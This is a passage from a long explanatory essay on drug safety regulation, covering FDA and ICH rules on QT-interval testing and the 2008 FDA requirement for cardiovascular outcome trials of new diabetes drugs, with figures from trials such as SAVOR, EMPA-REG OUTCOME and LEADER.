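| Average effect above 20 ms at the normal dose | Intensive for all patients in phases 2 and 3, possibly with 24-hour recordings |

Intensive monitoring protects the patients in the trial and shows how often their QTc rises above 500 ms. The sponsor should look closely at patients with other risk factors, such as low potassium, heart failure or poor kidney function. If the drug reaches the market, its label should normally carry a warning, the study results, and advice about dose and use with other QT-lengthening drugs.

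Regulators can still refuse the drug if its effect is substantial, especially when it has no clear advantage over existing treatments that serve most patients well. A warning may not be enough to get the drug approved if regulators doubt that doctors will follow it.

### One review team and a shared archive

In 2006 the FDA set up a central group, the QT Interdisciplinary Review Team, to advise on these studies. Its physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists worked with sponsors and the FDA divisions responsible for each type of drug. Between 2006 and 2011 the team handled more than 400 study protocols, 250 study reports and 400 other submissions, including requests to skip the study. Because one team saw the plans before the studies ran, companies with very different drugs received consistent advice on design.

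Reviewers could also examine the tracings. In June 2004 the FDA accepted a proposal from Mortara Instruments, a manufacturer of heart-tracing equipment, to build a digital archive. By 2013 it held about 6.1 million tracings, and FDA staff had used it to review more than 250 thorough QT studies. A reviewer could open any tracing, see where the sponsor had marked the start and end of the interval, and measure it again. But sponsors submitted ten-second extracts, and the FDA could not audit how they had picked them from longer recordings. In 2010 the FDA and Mortara began to extend the archive to continuous recordings.

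A 2006 agreement between the FDA and the Duke Clinical Research Institute led companies, academics and regulators to form the Cardiac Safety Research Consortium to use data from QT studies for joint research. Because the FDA's review team had hundreds of studies in one format, rather than one company's few, it could compare how different drugs behaved. The team soon found that a drug's concentration in the blood usually predicted its effect on the QTc, which later allowed many sponsors to skip the thorough QT study.

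### What the studies found

Most drugs tested do not lengthen the QT interval. Strauss reported that 19% of the clinical QT reports sent to the FDA between 2016 and 2020 showed lengthening. A third of the drugs responsible were for cancer, and 30% acted on the central nervous system. *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025), by three FDA staff, found that 70 of the 424 reports the agency reviewed between January 2016 and July 2024, or 17%, concerned drugs that lengthened the interval. Companies were by then already screening out compounds that block the hERG channel before testing drugs in volunteers, and the share would have been higher without that screening.

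The studies sometimes changed how doctors used older drugs. A thorough QT study confirmed a risk that doctors had reported with ondansetron, which treats nausea. Regulators limited the antidepressant citalopram to 40 mg a day, which probably made it safer but did not help patients who had done well on 60 mg. Palonosetron, a close relative of ondansetron, had carried warnings because of its drug class, and these were removed after it passed its own study.

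Newer non-cardiac drugs had a clean record up to 2013, and it may have lasted. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no drug had left the US market because of torsade since the FDA adopted the guideline. However, the only source they cite is the 2013 history, so for later years the claim rests on their own knowledge as FDA reviewers. The clean record also began with drugs approved after the European paper of 1997, about seven years before the guideline. Laboratory screening and greater caution among doctors must deserve part of the credit, but without a comparison group no one can work out how much.

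The main hidden loss is useful drugs that companies abandoned. The company that dropped eight of its 11 affected compounds did so before the guideline existed, but companies kept dropping such drugs afterward. Strauss pointed out that the guideline's stated purpose was to decide how much monitoring a drug needs, but companies often dropped any drug that showed an effect in the laboratory or in volunteers.

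### The price of a year of healthy life

*The cost-effectiveness of drug regulation* (Bouvy, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2012) estimated the guideline's cost to the public by modelling a typical QT-lengthening antipsychotic entering the American and European markets with and without the guideline. The paper estimated that the guideline cost about €2.4 million for each sudden cardiac death it prevented, and about €187,000 for each extra year of life in full health. The guideline was still not worth its cost when the researchers varied several of their assumptions. Rashmi Shah, who had negotiated the guideline for the European Union, was a co-author.

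Most of the modelled cost came from heart monitoring of people who use QT-lengthening drugs. A drug that passes the test needs no such monitoring, and more than four in five pass. The estimate is therefore strong evidence against monitoring every patient on an antipsychotic of this kind, but much weaker evidence against the test itself. It also covers only one type of drug. If a new hay fever drug lengthened the QT interval, doctors could prescribe another one, and patients would lose very little. The model leaves out the benefit of avoiding a risky drug in this way, although two hay fever drugs, terfenadine and astemizole, were among the reasons for the rule.

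### Whether a few milliseconds can stand in for deaths

The scientific objection to the study is that the QT interval is a surrogate for the outcome that matters to patients, sudden death. Verapamil, a heart drug, and ranolazine, an angina drug, lengthen the interval without appearing to cause torsade. Strauss explained that torsade needs both a long QT interval and a trigger, an extra beat that occurs when sodium and calcium flow into the cell and too little potassium flows out to oppose them. Verapamil reduces the calcium current and ranolazine the late sodium current, so the trigger is largely missing. Measuring the QT interval alone can't distinguish these drugs from cisapride.

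The negotiators accepted this, calling QT lengthening "an imperfect biomarker". They argued that torsade is too rare to count in trials. Because a long QT interval comes before torsade, a drug that doesn't lengthen the interval is very unlikely to cause it. Measuring QT is therefore much better for ruling out a risk of torsade than for establishing one, which suits a test officially meant to decide which drugs to study more closely.

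That defence is convincing when regulators use the test as its designers intended, but much less so when a company abandons a drug after a positive result or doctors avoid a useful medicine because of its label.

### From time points to concentrations

A thorough QT study is expensive partly because of how researchers analyse it. They treat each time point separately, so each needs enough volunteers to give a precise average. Every sponsor already runs small early trials in which volunteers take rising doses, often well above what patients will receive. A typical dose group there has six to eight people on the drug and two on placebo, too few for any single time point to show much. But if the effect depends on how much drug is in the blood, researchers can put all the doses and hours together and fit one line:

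effect on QTc = intercept + slope × concentration

Suppose the line has an intercept of zero and rises by 1 ms for every 100 nanograms of drug per millilitre of blood. Patients with failing kidneys clear the drug slowly and reach 400 nanograms per millilitre, so their predicted effect is 4 ms. If the standard error of that prediction is 2 ms, the upper bound is 7.3 ms, which is below the same 10 ms limit as before, so the drug passes. The line also gives predictions for doses and patients that nobody has studied, as long as the concentrations lie within the tested range.

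To test whether this worked, a consortium of drug companies and the Cardiac Safety Research Consortium ran a trial in 20 healthy volunteers. They agreed on the drugs, doses and analysis with the FDA beforehand. Ondansetron, quinine, dolasetron, moxifloxacin and dofetilide were known to lengthen the interval, and the hay fever drug levocetirizine was known not to. Nine volunteers took each drug and six took placebo, with a lower dose on the first day and a higher one on the second. A drug's effect counted as detected if its line sloped clearly upward and the upper bound was above 10 ms at the lower dose. For levocetirizine, the upper bound had to stay below 10 ms even at the higher dose.

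The analysis classified all six drugs correctly. One requirement, an upper bound above 10 ms, was easy to meet because small trials give wide intervals. The harder requirements were a clear slope for the five positive drugs and a negative result for levocetirizine. The researchers had chosen doses of the positive drugs to produce effects of around 10 ms or more, so the trial provided little evidence about weaker effects.

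Researchers tested that weakness by simulating 25,000 small trials with data from five thorough QT studies. Trials with nine people on the drug and six on placebo missed moxifloxacin's effect about 1% of the time in two of the three moxifloxacin datasets and about 5% of the time in the third. They missed the effect of ketoconazole, which peaked at 7.6 ms, 25 to 30% of the time. Small trials therefore reliably detect effects well above the limit but often miss those just below it, where the danger to patients is also least certain.

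The ICH discussion group met in Fukuoka in June 2015 and decided to revise its answers. In December, the regulators accepted concentration modelling as the main basis for a decision. A sponsor could now use data from early trials if it recorded and read the tracings as carefully as in a dedicated study. It could also leave out moxifloxacin if volunteers had reached concentrations far enough above the highest level that patients would plausibly reach, commonly twice that level. In the example above, that means 800 nanograms. A drug with a worrying 10 ms effect at 400 nanograms would have an effect of about 20 ms at 800, which even a small trial should detect.

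The method fails when a drug's effect on the QTc does not follow its concentration in the blood. Ji and colleagues describe macimorelin, a drug for diagnosing growth hormone deficiency, whose effect on the QTc lagged behind its blood level for unknown reasons. The sponsor had tested only one high dose in its thorough QT study. An FDA reviewer found that in an earlier trial with three doses, the QTc followed the same course over time at all three. A model fitted to the high dose alone would have predicted smaller effects at the lower doses. With the painkiller oliceridine, the effect faded after 12 hours even though volunteers kept receiving the drug.

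### Laboratory evidence returns

In 2005 the negotiators could not agree whether clean laboratory results could exempt a company from the clinical study. Strauss told his audience that for the next sixteen years companies used those results to make sure the first human trials were safe, and then everyone largely ignored them. The combined answers of February 2022, which cover both the clinical and the laboratory guideline, gave laboratory results a limited role in the final decision.

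Laboratory evidence counts only if it is "double negative". The drug must block hERG only at concentrations far above those in patients, with a wider margin than drugs known to cause torsade. It must also not lengthen the QT interval in animals at exposures above those in patients. A sponsor with both results can rely on early trials without moxifloxacin even if volunteers never reached twice the highest patient level. Strauss expected this to matter a good deal, because only about 40% of the studies using early trials had reached that level.

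The FDA accepted other evidence in place of a thorough QT study for nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in the Covid treatment Paxlovid, an example that Ji and colleagues work through. The sponsor gave a high dose to ten healthy volunteers, who reached 1.5 times the highest expected patient level, short of the usual twofold margin. The modelled effect stayed under the limit, and monkeys showed no QT lengthening at twice that patient level. In the hERG test, even the highest concentration blocked only 12% of the current, so the researchers had to extrapolate to estimate the margin. Their estimates ranged from 173 to 2,726 times the patient level, but even the lowest is well above the margins for dofetilide (59) and moxifloxacin (22), both known to lengthen the QT interval.

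Laboratory evidence still does not replace human data and only makes up for a gap in them. The 2022 answers also included a route for drugs that sponsors cannot give to healthy people or compare with placebo, which are mostly cancer drugs. For these drugs, the FDA would usually conclude only that there was no large effect, meaning 20 ms or more, but with strong enough laboratory and animal evidence it could conclude that the risk was low. Ji and colleagues reported that no sponsor had obtained that conclusion by 2025.

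### Where practice stands in 2025 and 2026

Ji and colleagues sorted the 424 reports by the route each sponsor had taken:

| Route | Placebo | Positive control | Concentration to cover | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough QT study | Required | Required | Highest level that patients could plausibly reach | 47% |
| Modelling of early trials | Required | Optional | Twice that level, or that level with clean laboratory and animal results | 26% |
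| Alternative study, where neither of the others is feasible | Optional | Optional | Ordinary level in patients | 27% |

Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the reports in 2016 to 41% in 2023, while modelling of early trials rose from 6% to 39%. Most of the fall came in 2017. The number of thorough QT studies stayed fairly steady, and their share fell because companies submitted more reports of the other kinds. Modelling has therefore not replaced the thorough QT study so far, but sponsors now have a choice that they did not have in 2005.

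Many companies don't use the modelling route. In 72% of the 134 thorough QT studies that began in 2016 or later, the sponsor had not asked to use it. The FDA had refused 36 of the other 38 requests, mostly because volunteers had not reached high enough drug concentrations. These figures cover only companies that went on to run the full study, so they do not give the FDA's overall refusal rate. The full study has also become cheaper, because by 2018 most sponsors analysed it with a concentration model. The median number of participants was 35% lower in crossover studies that used the model, and 67% lower in studies with separate groups.

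Early modelling also gives a company its answer sooner. *Evaluation of clinical cardiac safety of zilurgisertib*, a paper by researchers who were developing that experimental drug, points out that modelling describes the risk more fully than a positive or negative result does. A company can see the concentration at which a problem would begin, and perhaps choose a lower dose instead of dropping the drug.

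The latest revision, which the ICH approved in August 2026 and the FDA published in October, narrows the group of drugs that need testing. The 2005 guideline covered nearly every drug that reaches the bloodstream, and in 2014 regulators exempted large proteins and antibodies, which are unlikely to interact directly with the hERG channel. Regulators now sort all types of drug by whether they could plausibly reach the binding site inside the channel. Antibodies still need no thorough QT study, and neither do chains of naturally occurring amino acids or certain drugs made from short strands of genetic material, unless something else suggests a risk. Small molecules, which can enter cells and reach the site, still need the full set of laboratory tests. New types of drug whose behaviour is unknown generally need the same tests, and regulators can move them to another group as evidence builds up.

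The revision helps less with drugs like verapamil. If a drug blocks hERG, its sponsor may run further tests of the drug's effects on the sodium and calcium currents, or use a computer model of the heart to estimate the risk of torsade. These studies are optional, and regulators weigh them case by case.

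## How the FDA came to ask for heart-safety trials of every new diabetes drug

In type 2 diabetes the body responds poorly to insulin, and blood sugar stays too high. Doctors track it with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Before 2008 the FDA approved diabetes drugs that lowered HbA1c if testing had found no major side effects. Like the QT interval, HbA1c is a surrogate measure, but it stood in for a drug's benefit rather than a harm.

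Lowering blood sugar relieves thirst and blurred vision, and over the years it protects the small blood vessels of the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Its effect on the heart was much less certain, and heart disease kills most people with diabetes. Goldfine, a Harvard diabetes specialist who sat on the FDA's advisory committee for these medicines, wrote in *Assessing the Cardiovascular Safety of Diabetes Therapies* (2008) that no one had proved that lowering blood sugar with any drug directly benefits the heart. The agency had approved eight new classes of diabetes drug since 1995, and she considered the long-term heart risks of many of them poorly understood.

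The trials behind those approvals were unlikely to reveal such risks. They were typically short and tended to exclude people who already had heart or kidney disease, according to *The Landscape of Glucose-Lowering Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes*. Among the typical programmes of the period that FDA (2018) described in a background paper for its advisers, the company testing liraglutide left out patients with significant cardiovascular disease, and only 3 to 13% of patients in the main saxagliptin trials had a history of coronary artery disease.

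Doctors were also unlikely to notice the harm. Torsade is so unusual that a cardiologist who sees it will look for a cause. But people with diabetes already have two to four times the usual risk of heart disease, so when one has a heart attack, the doctor has little reason to suspect a drug. Goldfine pointed out that doctors' voluntary reports reveal little about events that the disease itself commonly causes.

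### Muraglitazar: a warning in the FDA's own files

The first warning that a diabetes drug might harm the heart came in 1970, when the University Group Diabetes Program, an American trial, reported on patients who had taken a fixed dose of tolbutamide for five to eight years. They died of cardiovascular causes at about two and a half times the rate of patients treated by diet alone, although their total death rate was not significantly higher. Tolbutamide is a sulfonylurea, one of the oldest groups of diabetes pills.

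Muraglitazar came 35 years later. It acts on two receptors, PPAR-alpha and PPAR-gamma, that switch on genes for handling fat and sugar. On 9 September 2005 an FDA advisory committee voted 8 to 1 to recommend approval. The agency had posted its briefing documents online the day before. Three researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, Steven Nissen, Eric Topol and Kathy Wolski, used them to add up the heart attacks, strokes and deaths in five trials. Nissen told HealthDay that he treated it as "a public health emergency", and the team finished in little more than a month.

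There were 35 such events among 2,374 patients on muraglitazar (1.47%) and 9 among 1,351 patients on a placebo or pioglitazone, a related drug (0.67%). The relative risk was 2.23, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 4.66. This result depended heavily on the nine events in the comparison group. With 13, the relative risk would have been about 1.5.

Julie Golden, the FDA's reviewer, had noticed the same imbalance before the vote. MDedge's *Fate of Dual-Action Diabetes Drug in Limbo* reports that she traced most of it to one trial, in which 11 patients on muraglitazar had events and none on placebo did. She warned the committee that one more death in either group could change the comparison. Bristol-Myers Squibb, the manufacturer, argued that patients had taken muraglitazar for longer than others had taken placebo. It found fewer events per year of treatment on muraglitazar than on placebo, but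 more than on pioglitazone. James Brophy of McGill University replied that the company had included 495 patients on doses of 2.5 mg or less, which were too low to work, and that none of them had an event. MDedge reports that without these patients, the event rate on muraglitazar was 20% higher than on placebo and 67% higher than in the two comparison groups combined.

By then the FDA had asked the company for more safety data. Bristol-Myers Squibb estimated that a suitable trial would take about five years and dropped the drug. The FDA had treated the problem as one company's, and other diabetes drugs continued to reach the market on evidence that they lowered HbA1c.

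### Rosiglitazone and the 42 trials

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, acts on one of the same receptors. The FDA approved it in 1999, and many patients were taking it when Nissen and Wolski (2007) published a pooled analysis of its trials, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*. They searched the FDA's website, published papers and the manufacturer's trial registry for trials that lasted more than 24 weeks and randomly assigned patients to rosiglitazone or a control group. Of the 42 trials in the final analysis, 27 had never appeared in a journal.

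| | Rosiglitazone | Other treatment | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15,560 | 12,283 | |
| Heart attacks | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |

The raw totals seem to contradict the first odds ratio, since 0.55% of the rosiglitazone patients had heart attacks and 0.59% of the others did. Nissen and Wolski compared the groups within each trial and then combined the comparisons, which is the right method when trials divide their patients unequally. In ADOPT, one of the largest and longest trials, twice as many patients took other drugs as took rosiglitazone. Patients are more likely to have a heart attack during a longer trial, so ADOPT raised the comparison group's rate in the raw totals.

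The analysis had weaknesses, and Nissen and Wolski listed many of them. None of the trials was designed to study heart attacks. In all but one, no panel had checked the reported events, and the definitions of a heart attack were unavailable. Nissen and Wolski had only summary counts, so they could not tell when events happened or whether the same patient had both a heart attack and a cardiovascular death. There were so few events that reclassifying a handful could have changed the result. They also left out six eligible trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of heart disease, because their method could not calculate a ratio from zeros. Nissen disclosed research funding from several drug companies, including Takeda, which sold the rival drug pioglitazone.

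George Diamond and colleagues reanalysed the data with other methods, and HealthDay reported that their odds ratios were lower and no longer statistically significant. GlaxoSmithKline objected that long-term trials were better evidence than a pooled analysis and that its own trials showed no added risk. In July 2007, *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* reported the first results of one of these, a large trial of rosiglitazone's effects on the heart. It found that the drug raised the risk of heart failure but not of cardiovascular death, and that there were too few data to settle the question of heart attacks. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2009 review, found that every pooled analysis of the drug leaned towards more heart attacks, whatever the method. These analyses suggested a risk but fell well short of proving it, and by 2013 the FDA had become much less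 worried about the drug.

In July 2007, two FDA committees met jointly to consider rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug suspected of causing heart attacks. They voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to a higher risk with the drug, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. They also voted 22 to 1 to advise the FDA to leave it on sale, according to Turner (2020), in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*. Turner had testified at the meeting that the pooled analysis was too poor to deserve any weight. Both votes make sense if members thought the risk probable but too uncertain to justify removing a drug that lowered blood sugar.

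### ACCORD and the doubt about blood sugar itself

The ACCORD trial raised a broader question because it tested a treatment goal rather than a particular drug. Researchers enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes who had heart disease or a high risk of it, at 77 clinics in the United States and Canada. Using whichever drugs they needed, doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6% in half the patients (the intensive group) and the usual 7.0 to 7.9% in the other half (the standard group). The intensive group reached 6.4% and the standard group 7.5%, according to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*.

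The intensive treatment had worked by the usual standard for approving a diabetes drug, but 257 patients in that group died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined were slightly less common with intensive treatment (352 against 371), but that difference could easily have been chance. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years instead of the planned five.

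Nobody established why more patients in the intensive group had died. Severe low blood sugar was an obvious suspect, since it affected 16.2% of that group and 5.1% of the other. But later analyses found other predictors of death, including a high HbA1c at the start, according to *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*. ADVANCE, a trial of similar size, brought HbA1c down to the same 6.4% without any increase in deaths. ACCORD therefore showed that a good HbA1c result could not guarantee that a treatment was safe for the heart, though not that lowering blood sugar is dangerous in general. Regulators had been relying on HbA1c for every diabetes drug.

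### The committee's advice in July 2008

The FDA's committee on diabetes drugs met on 1 and 2 July 2008 and advised, by 14 votes to 2, that companies should have to provide long-term heart data even if a drug had shown no sign of heart trouble in its trials. FDAnews' *Diabetes Drugs Must Undergo Cardiac Safety Studies, Advisory Committee Says* reports that members had in mind a trial of about five years, which could still be running when the FDA approved the drug. Companies could instead provide other evidence that ruled out an unacceptable risk. Eric Felner, a children's diabetes specialist at Emory University, voted against the requirement because he feared long delays for new drugs.

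According to Goldfine, committee members agreed that lowering blood sugar was reason enough to approve a diabetes drug, so a company should have to rule out serious harm to the heart but should not have to prove a benefit. They discussed a short trial before approval to exclude a large risk and a longer one afterwards to exclude a smaller one. Goldfine worried about the second trial, because companies lose their sense of urgency once a drug is on sale. She suggested that the FDA use its new powers over approved drugs to make companies report their progress, and restrict or withdraw drugs whose trials fell behind.

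### A hundred letters, then a rule without a comment period

BioCentury's *Diabetes safety test* (2008) reported on 15 December that over the previous six weeks the FDA had written privately to companies with diabetes drugs in human trials, telling them they would have to rule out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before approval. The agency sent more than 100 letters, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's Diabetes Guidance On CV Risk Will Get First Test*. A few days after the BioCentury report, the FDA published the same standard as final guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), and put it into effect at once.

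The FDA explained in the Federal Register's *Guidance for Industry on Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) that it had skipped its usual step of publishing a draft for comment because companies with trials under way needed the guidance immediately. People could still send comments, which the agency would consider when it finished a broader guidance on diabetes drugs. The FDA issued the guidance less than six months after the committee's vote, while the ICH had spent two years on the heart-rhythm guideline. As a result, nobody outside the agency had a formal chance to dispute the numbers before the guidance was issued, and the FDA didn't explain in it how it chose them.

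Formally, the guidance was only advice, but a company that needed the FDA's approval could hardly ignore it. Mary Parks, who headed the FDA division responsible for diabetes drugs, said one standard would apply to all drugs in development, including those close to approval. She admitted that the standard might be harder on companies already in phase 2 or 3, because they had not designed their trials to meet it. Mary Pendergast, a former FDA official who had become a consultant, said some companies would find the change very difficult without a warning or a gradual introduction.

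### Why the class was every new drug for type 2 diabetes

Most of the drugs that caused dangerous heart rhythms blocked the same potassium channel, so the regulators who wrote the heart-rhythm guideline had a mechanism to work from. The suspected heart risks of diabetes treatment had no such common cause. Tolbutamide makes the pancreas release more insulin, while rosiglitazone and muraglitazar make the body respond better to it. In the ACCORD trial, the suspected cause was a blood-sugar target that doctors used several drugs to reach.

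The obvious alternative was a narrower class, limited to drugs that act on PPAR receptors. Companies had asked to test more than 50 such new drugs in humans, and none had reached the market in over six years. But pioglitazone, rosiglitazone's closest relative on the market, seemed if anything to protect the heart. In a large trial, it reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths, counted together, by 16%. That class would have grouped pioglitazone with rosiglitazone and left out any new sulfonylurea.

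Every diabetes drug could win approval based on HbA1c, and patients with a high risk of heart disease would then take it for many years. These shared features are a sensible basis for treating the drugs as a class when regulators cannot tell which ones are dangerous, but the class then includes companies whose drugs have nothing to do with the original problem. The FDA left out type 1 diabetes, in which patients need insulin immediately to survive and long heart-safety trials may not be practical.

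### Why drugs already on sale escaped

The rule did not apply to rosiglitazone (Avandia), the drug that had done most to prompt it. The FDA said it would address marketed drugs in separate guidance. Parks told the Pink Sheet that there was "no definitive evidence" that any of them raised cardiovascular risk, and that doctors had long experience with them. The newsletter noted that stricter requirements for new drugs could delay competition for Avandia and other existing products.

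Parks's argument is unconvincing. There was no definitive evidence against the new drugs either, yet the FDA was asking their makers for trials. Long experience with a drug is also a poor guide to heart attack risk in people with diabetes, for the reason Goldfine gave. The FDA probably treated old drugs differently for practical reasons. It has less power over companies after approval, and its authority to order studies did not extend to generic copies of old drugs such as the sulfonylureas.

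### Two limits on risk

The guidance asked companies to design their phase 2 and 3 trials so that the results could be pooled. An independent committee, unaware of which patients had taken the drug, would judge every suspected heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. The company would then calculate the risk ratio, meaning the risk on the new drug divided by the risk on the comparison treatment, along with its 95% interval. The upper end of that interval decided what happened next:

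| Upper end of the interval before approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needs more data before it applies, usually from a large safety trial |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug, but the company must generally run a trial after approval to get below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA can approve the drug, generally without a further heart trial |

The FDA intended to order the later trial under section 505(o)(3), so for most companies the second step would be legally binding even though the first was not. A company could also fail with an upper bound below 1.8. The FDA gave the example of an estimated ratio of 1.5, which would not be reassuring even with an acceptable upper bound, because the drug would probably be doing harm.

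At a typical rate of 20 events per 1,000 patients a year, a risk ratio of 1.8 would mean 16 extra events, and a ratio of 1.3 would mean 6. The final limit of 1.3 was in the middle of the 1.2 to 1.4 range that most of the committee had found reasonable.

### How many heart attacks a trial has to count

The precision of such a trial depends almost entirely on the number of events, however many patients it enrolls. If researchers divide the patients equally and count d events in total, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√d. The interval's upper end lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. For the trial to pass nine times out of ten when the drug has no effect on risk, there must be room for another 1.28 standard errors of bad luck. So the logarithm of the limit M has to equal (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√d, and solving for d gives

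d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)² ≈ 42 / (ln M)²

| Limit | Events needed | Patient-years at 2% a year | Highest estimate that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 6,100 | 1.26 |
| 1.4 | 372 | 18,600 | 1.14 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 30,550 | 1.11 |
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 63,250 | 1.07 |

Novo Nordisk, for example, used numbers like these in SUSTAIN-6, its preapproval trial of semaglutide. It designed the trial to rule out a ratio of 1.8 and to continue until at least 122 events had occurred.

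The table shows why the FDA needed two steps. The trials of muraglitazar had produced 44 events among 3,725 patients, about a third of the number needed to meet the first limit. To meet the final limit before approval, a company would have had to follow some 10,000 patients for three years, while patients waited for each new drug. With a limit of 1.2, the strictest that most of the committee had in mind, the trial would have been twice as large.

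The rule could still let a harmful drug through. A drug that raised the risk by 30% would pass a trial with 611 events only about one time in 40, but one that raised it by 15% would pass about one time in three. A 15% increase would mean 3 extra events a year for every 1,000 patients, or 3,000 a year if a million people took the drug.

A company can collect events faster by enrolling sicker patients. Raising the share who have an event each year from 2% to 4% halves the patient-years a trial needs. The FDA encouraged companies to include older patients and those with advanced diabetes or poor kidney function, since these people would take the drug after approval. Goldfine saw an ethical problem with recruiting mainly people who had recently had heart attacks. Such patients are the least able to withstand a harmful drug, and she thought the risk was justified only if there was good reason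 to expect the drug to help them.

Drug companies complained mainly about the cost. Timothy Morris, chief financial officer of Vivus, which was testing a drug for diabetes and obesity, estimated that a company might need 4,000 to 6,000 patients at about $30,000 each. That comes to $120 million to $180 million, before the extra expense of longer follow-up. His patient estimate fits the first limit, since 6,000 patients followed for a year would produce about 120 events. Nissen called the guidance "moderate" and doubted that it would lengthen development much. His view was plausible for the trials before approval, but the later trial needed five times as many events.

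## What the diabetes trials found and why the FDA dropped the requirement

After approving a new diabetes drug, the FDA generally ordered its maker to run the larger heart trial described in the 2008 guidance. William Chong, then acting head of the FDA division for diabetes drugs, showed the agency's advisers the standard wording of these orders in *Introductory Remarks* (Chong, 2018). In each order the FDA wrote that some diabetes medicines had shown signals of serious cardiovascular risk, that the available data had not ruled out the same risk for this product, and that only a clinical trial would be enough. So a company had to test its own drug because other companies' drugs had shown signs of risk.

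More than 190,000 people with type 2 diabetes took part in such trials over the next ten years, according to Healio's *FDA committee narrowly supports continued CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018).

### No rise in heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths

Five of the trials cover the three main groups of new drugs. Saxagliptin, alogliptin and sitagliptin are DPP-4 inhibitors, which slow the breakdown of gut hormones that prompt the pancreas to release insulin. Liraglutide imitates one of those hormones, GLP-1. Empagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine.

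In each trial, researchers randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo, and doctors could adjust every patient's other medicines, including those for blood sugar. The trials therefore compared adding the new drug with adding whatever else a doctor would have chosen.

| Trial | Drug | Patients | Average follow-up | Had an event on the drug | Had an event on placebo | Hazard ratio (interval) |
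|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 | Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 2.1 years | 7.4% | 7.4% | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| EXAMINE | Alogliptin | 5,380 | 1.5 years | 11.3% | 11.8% | 0.96 (0.80 to 1.16) |
| TECOS | Sitagliptin | 14,671 | 3.0 years | 11.4% | 11.6% | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME | Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 3.1 years | 10.5% | 12.1% | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| LEADER | Liraglutide | 9,340 | 3.8 years | 13.0% | 14.9% | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) |

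An event was a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death, and TECOS also counted hospital admissions for unstable angina. The confidence interval for EXAMINE is 98%, and the others are 95% or very close to it.

All five drugs passed the final limit of 1.3, and their highest upper bound was 1.16. Lixisenatide, semaglutide, canagliflozin and exenatide, whose trials FDA staff presented to the same advisers, also passed. SAVOR had 1,222 events, twice the 611 that the limit required, and its interval matches the one given by the standard error formula, 2/√d.

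The trials also showed how little companies had known before. Saxagliptin's original application contained 40 cardiovascular events, liraglutide's 38 and alogliptin's 18. FDA reviewers had to search for them in records that nobody had collected for that purpose. The same heart attack could be listed under heart disorders, test results or complications of a procedure, depending on how the local doctor had described it. In saxagliptin's early trials, 0.7% of patients on the drug had an event, compared with 1.3% of the others (an odds ratio of 0.52), so the drug seemed to halve the risk. SAVOR, with 30 times as many events, found no effect. *Saxagliptin and cardiovascular outcomes in patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a report of research funded by AstraZeneca and Bristol-Myers Squibb, concluded that doctors would need other ways to reduce patients' heart risk.

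### Fewer deaths with empagliflozin

The makers of empagliflozin had to show that it did no serious harm to the heart. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, 137 of 2,333 patients on placebo died of cardiovascular causes (5.9%), compared with 172 of 4,687 on empagliflozin (3.7%). The hazard ratio was 0.62 (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.77). That is about 22 fewer cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 patients over three years, a large effect for a blood sugar drug.

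The result was also odd because heart attacks fell only slightly (0.87, from 0.70 to 1.09) and the estimate for strokes suggested an increase (1.24, from 0.92 to 1.67). When the FDA's advisers met in June 2016, they voted 23 to 0 that the drug posed no unacceptable cardiovascular risk, according to SAC Tracker, a record of such meetings. They split 12 to 11 on whether the trial provided substantial evidence of fewer cardiovascular deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Panel Votes to Establish That Diabetes Drug Reduces CV Mortality* (2016) reports that every practising cardiologist on the panel voted yes. In December the FDA approved empagliflozin for reducing cardiovascular deaths in adults with type 2 diabetes and heart disease. Turner notes that no diabetes drug had received such an approval before.

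LEADER then found a similar benefit for liraglutide. In the liraglutide group, 4.7% of patients died of cardiovascular causes and 8.2% died of any cause, compared with 6.0% and 9.6% in the control group. The review *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists* notes that the two groups began to diverge only after 12 to 18 months. A trial as short as EXAMINE would probably have missed the difference.

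Doctors changed how they treated patients. In 2018 the American Diabetes Association and its European counterpart recommended using SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 drugs earlier for patients at high risk of heart disease. In 2008 Goldfine had seen no proof that any diabetes drug helped the heart. These drugs did, though it is doubtful that they did so by lowering blood sugar, since placebo patients also received treatment for blood sugar.

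### Whether one drug's harm belongs to its class

Saxagliptin did cause a problem that the trial was not designed to find. In SAVOR, 289 patients on the drug were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51), and the drug group had about 7 extra admissions for every 1,000 patients over two years. Heart failure was not part of the combined outcome that the FDA had asked companies to count, so saxagliptin passed its test with a hazard ratio of 1.00.

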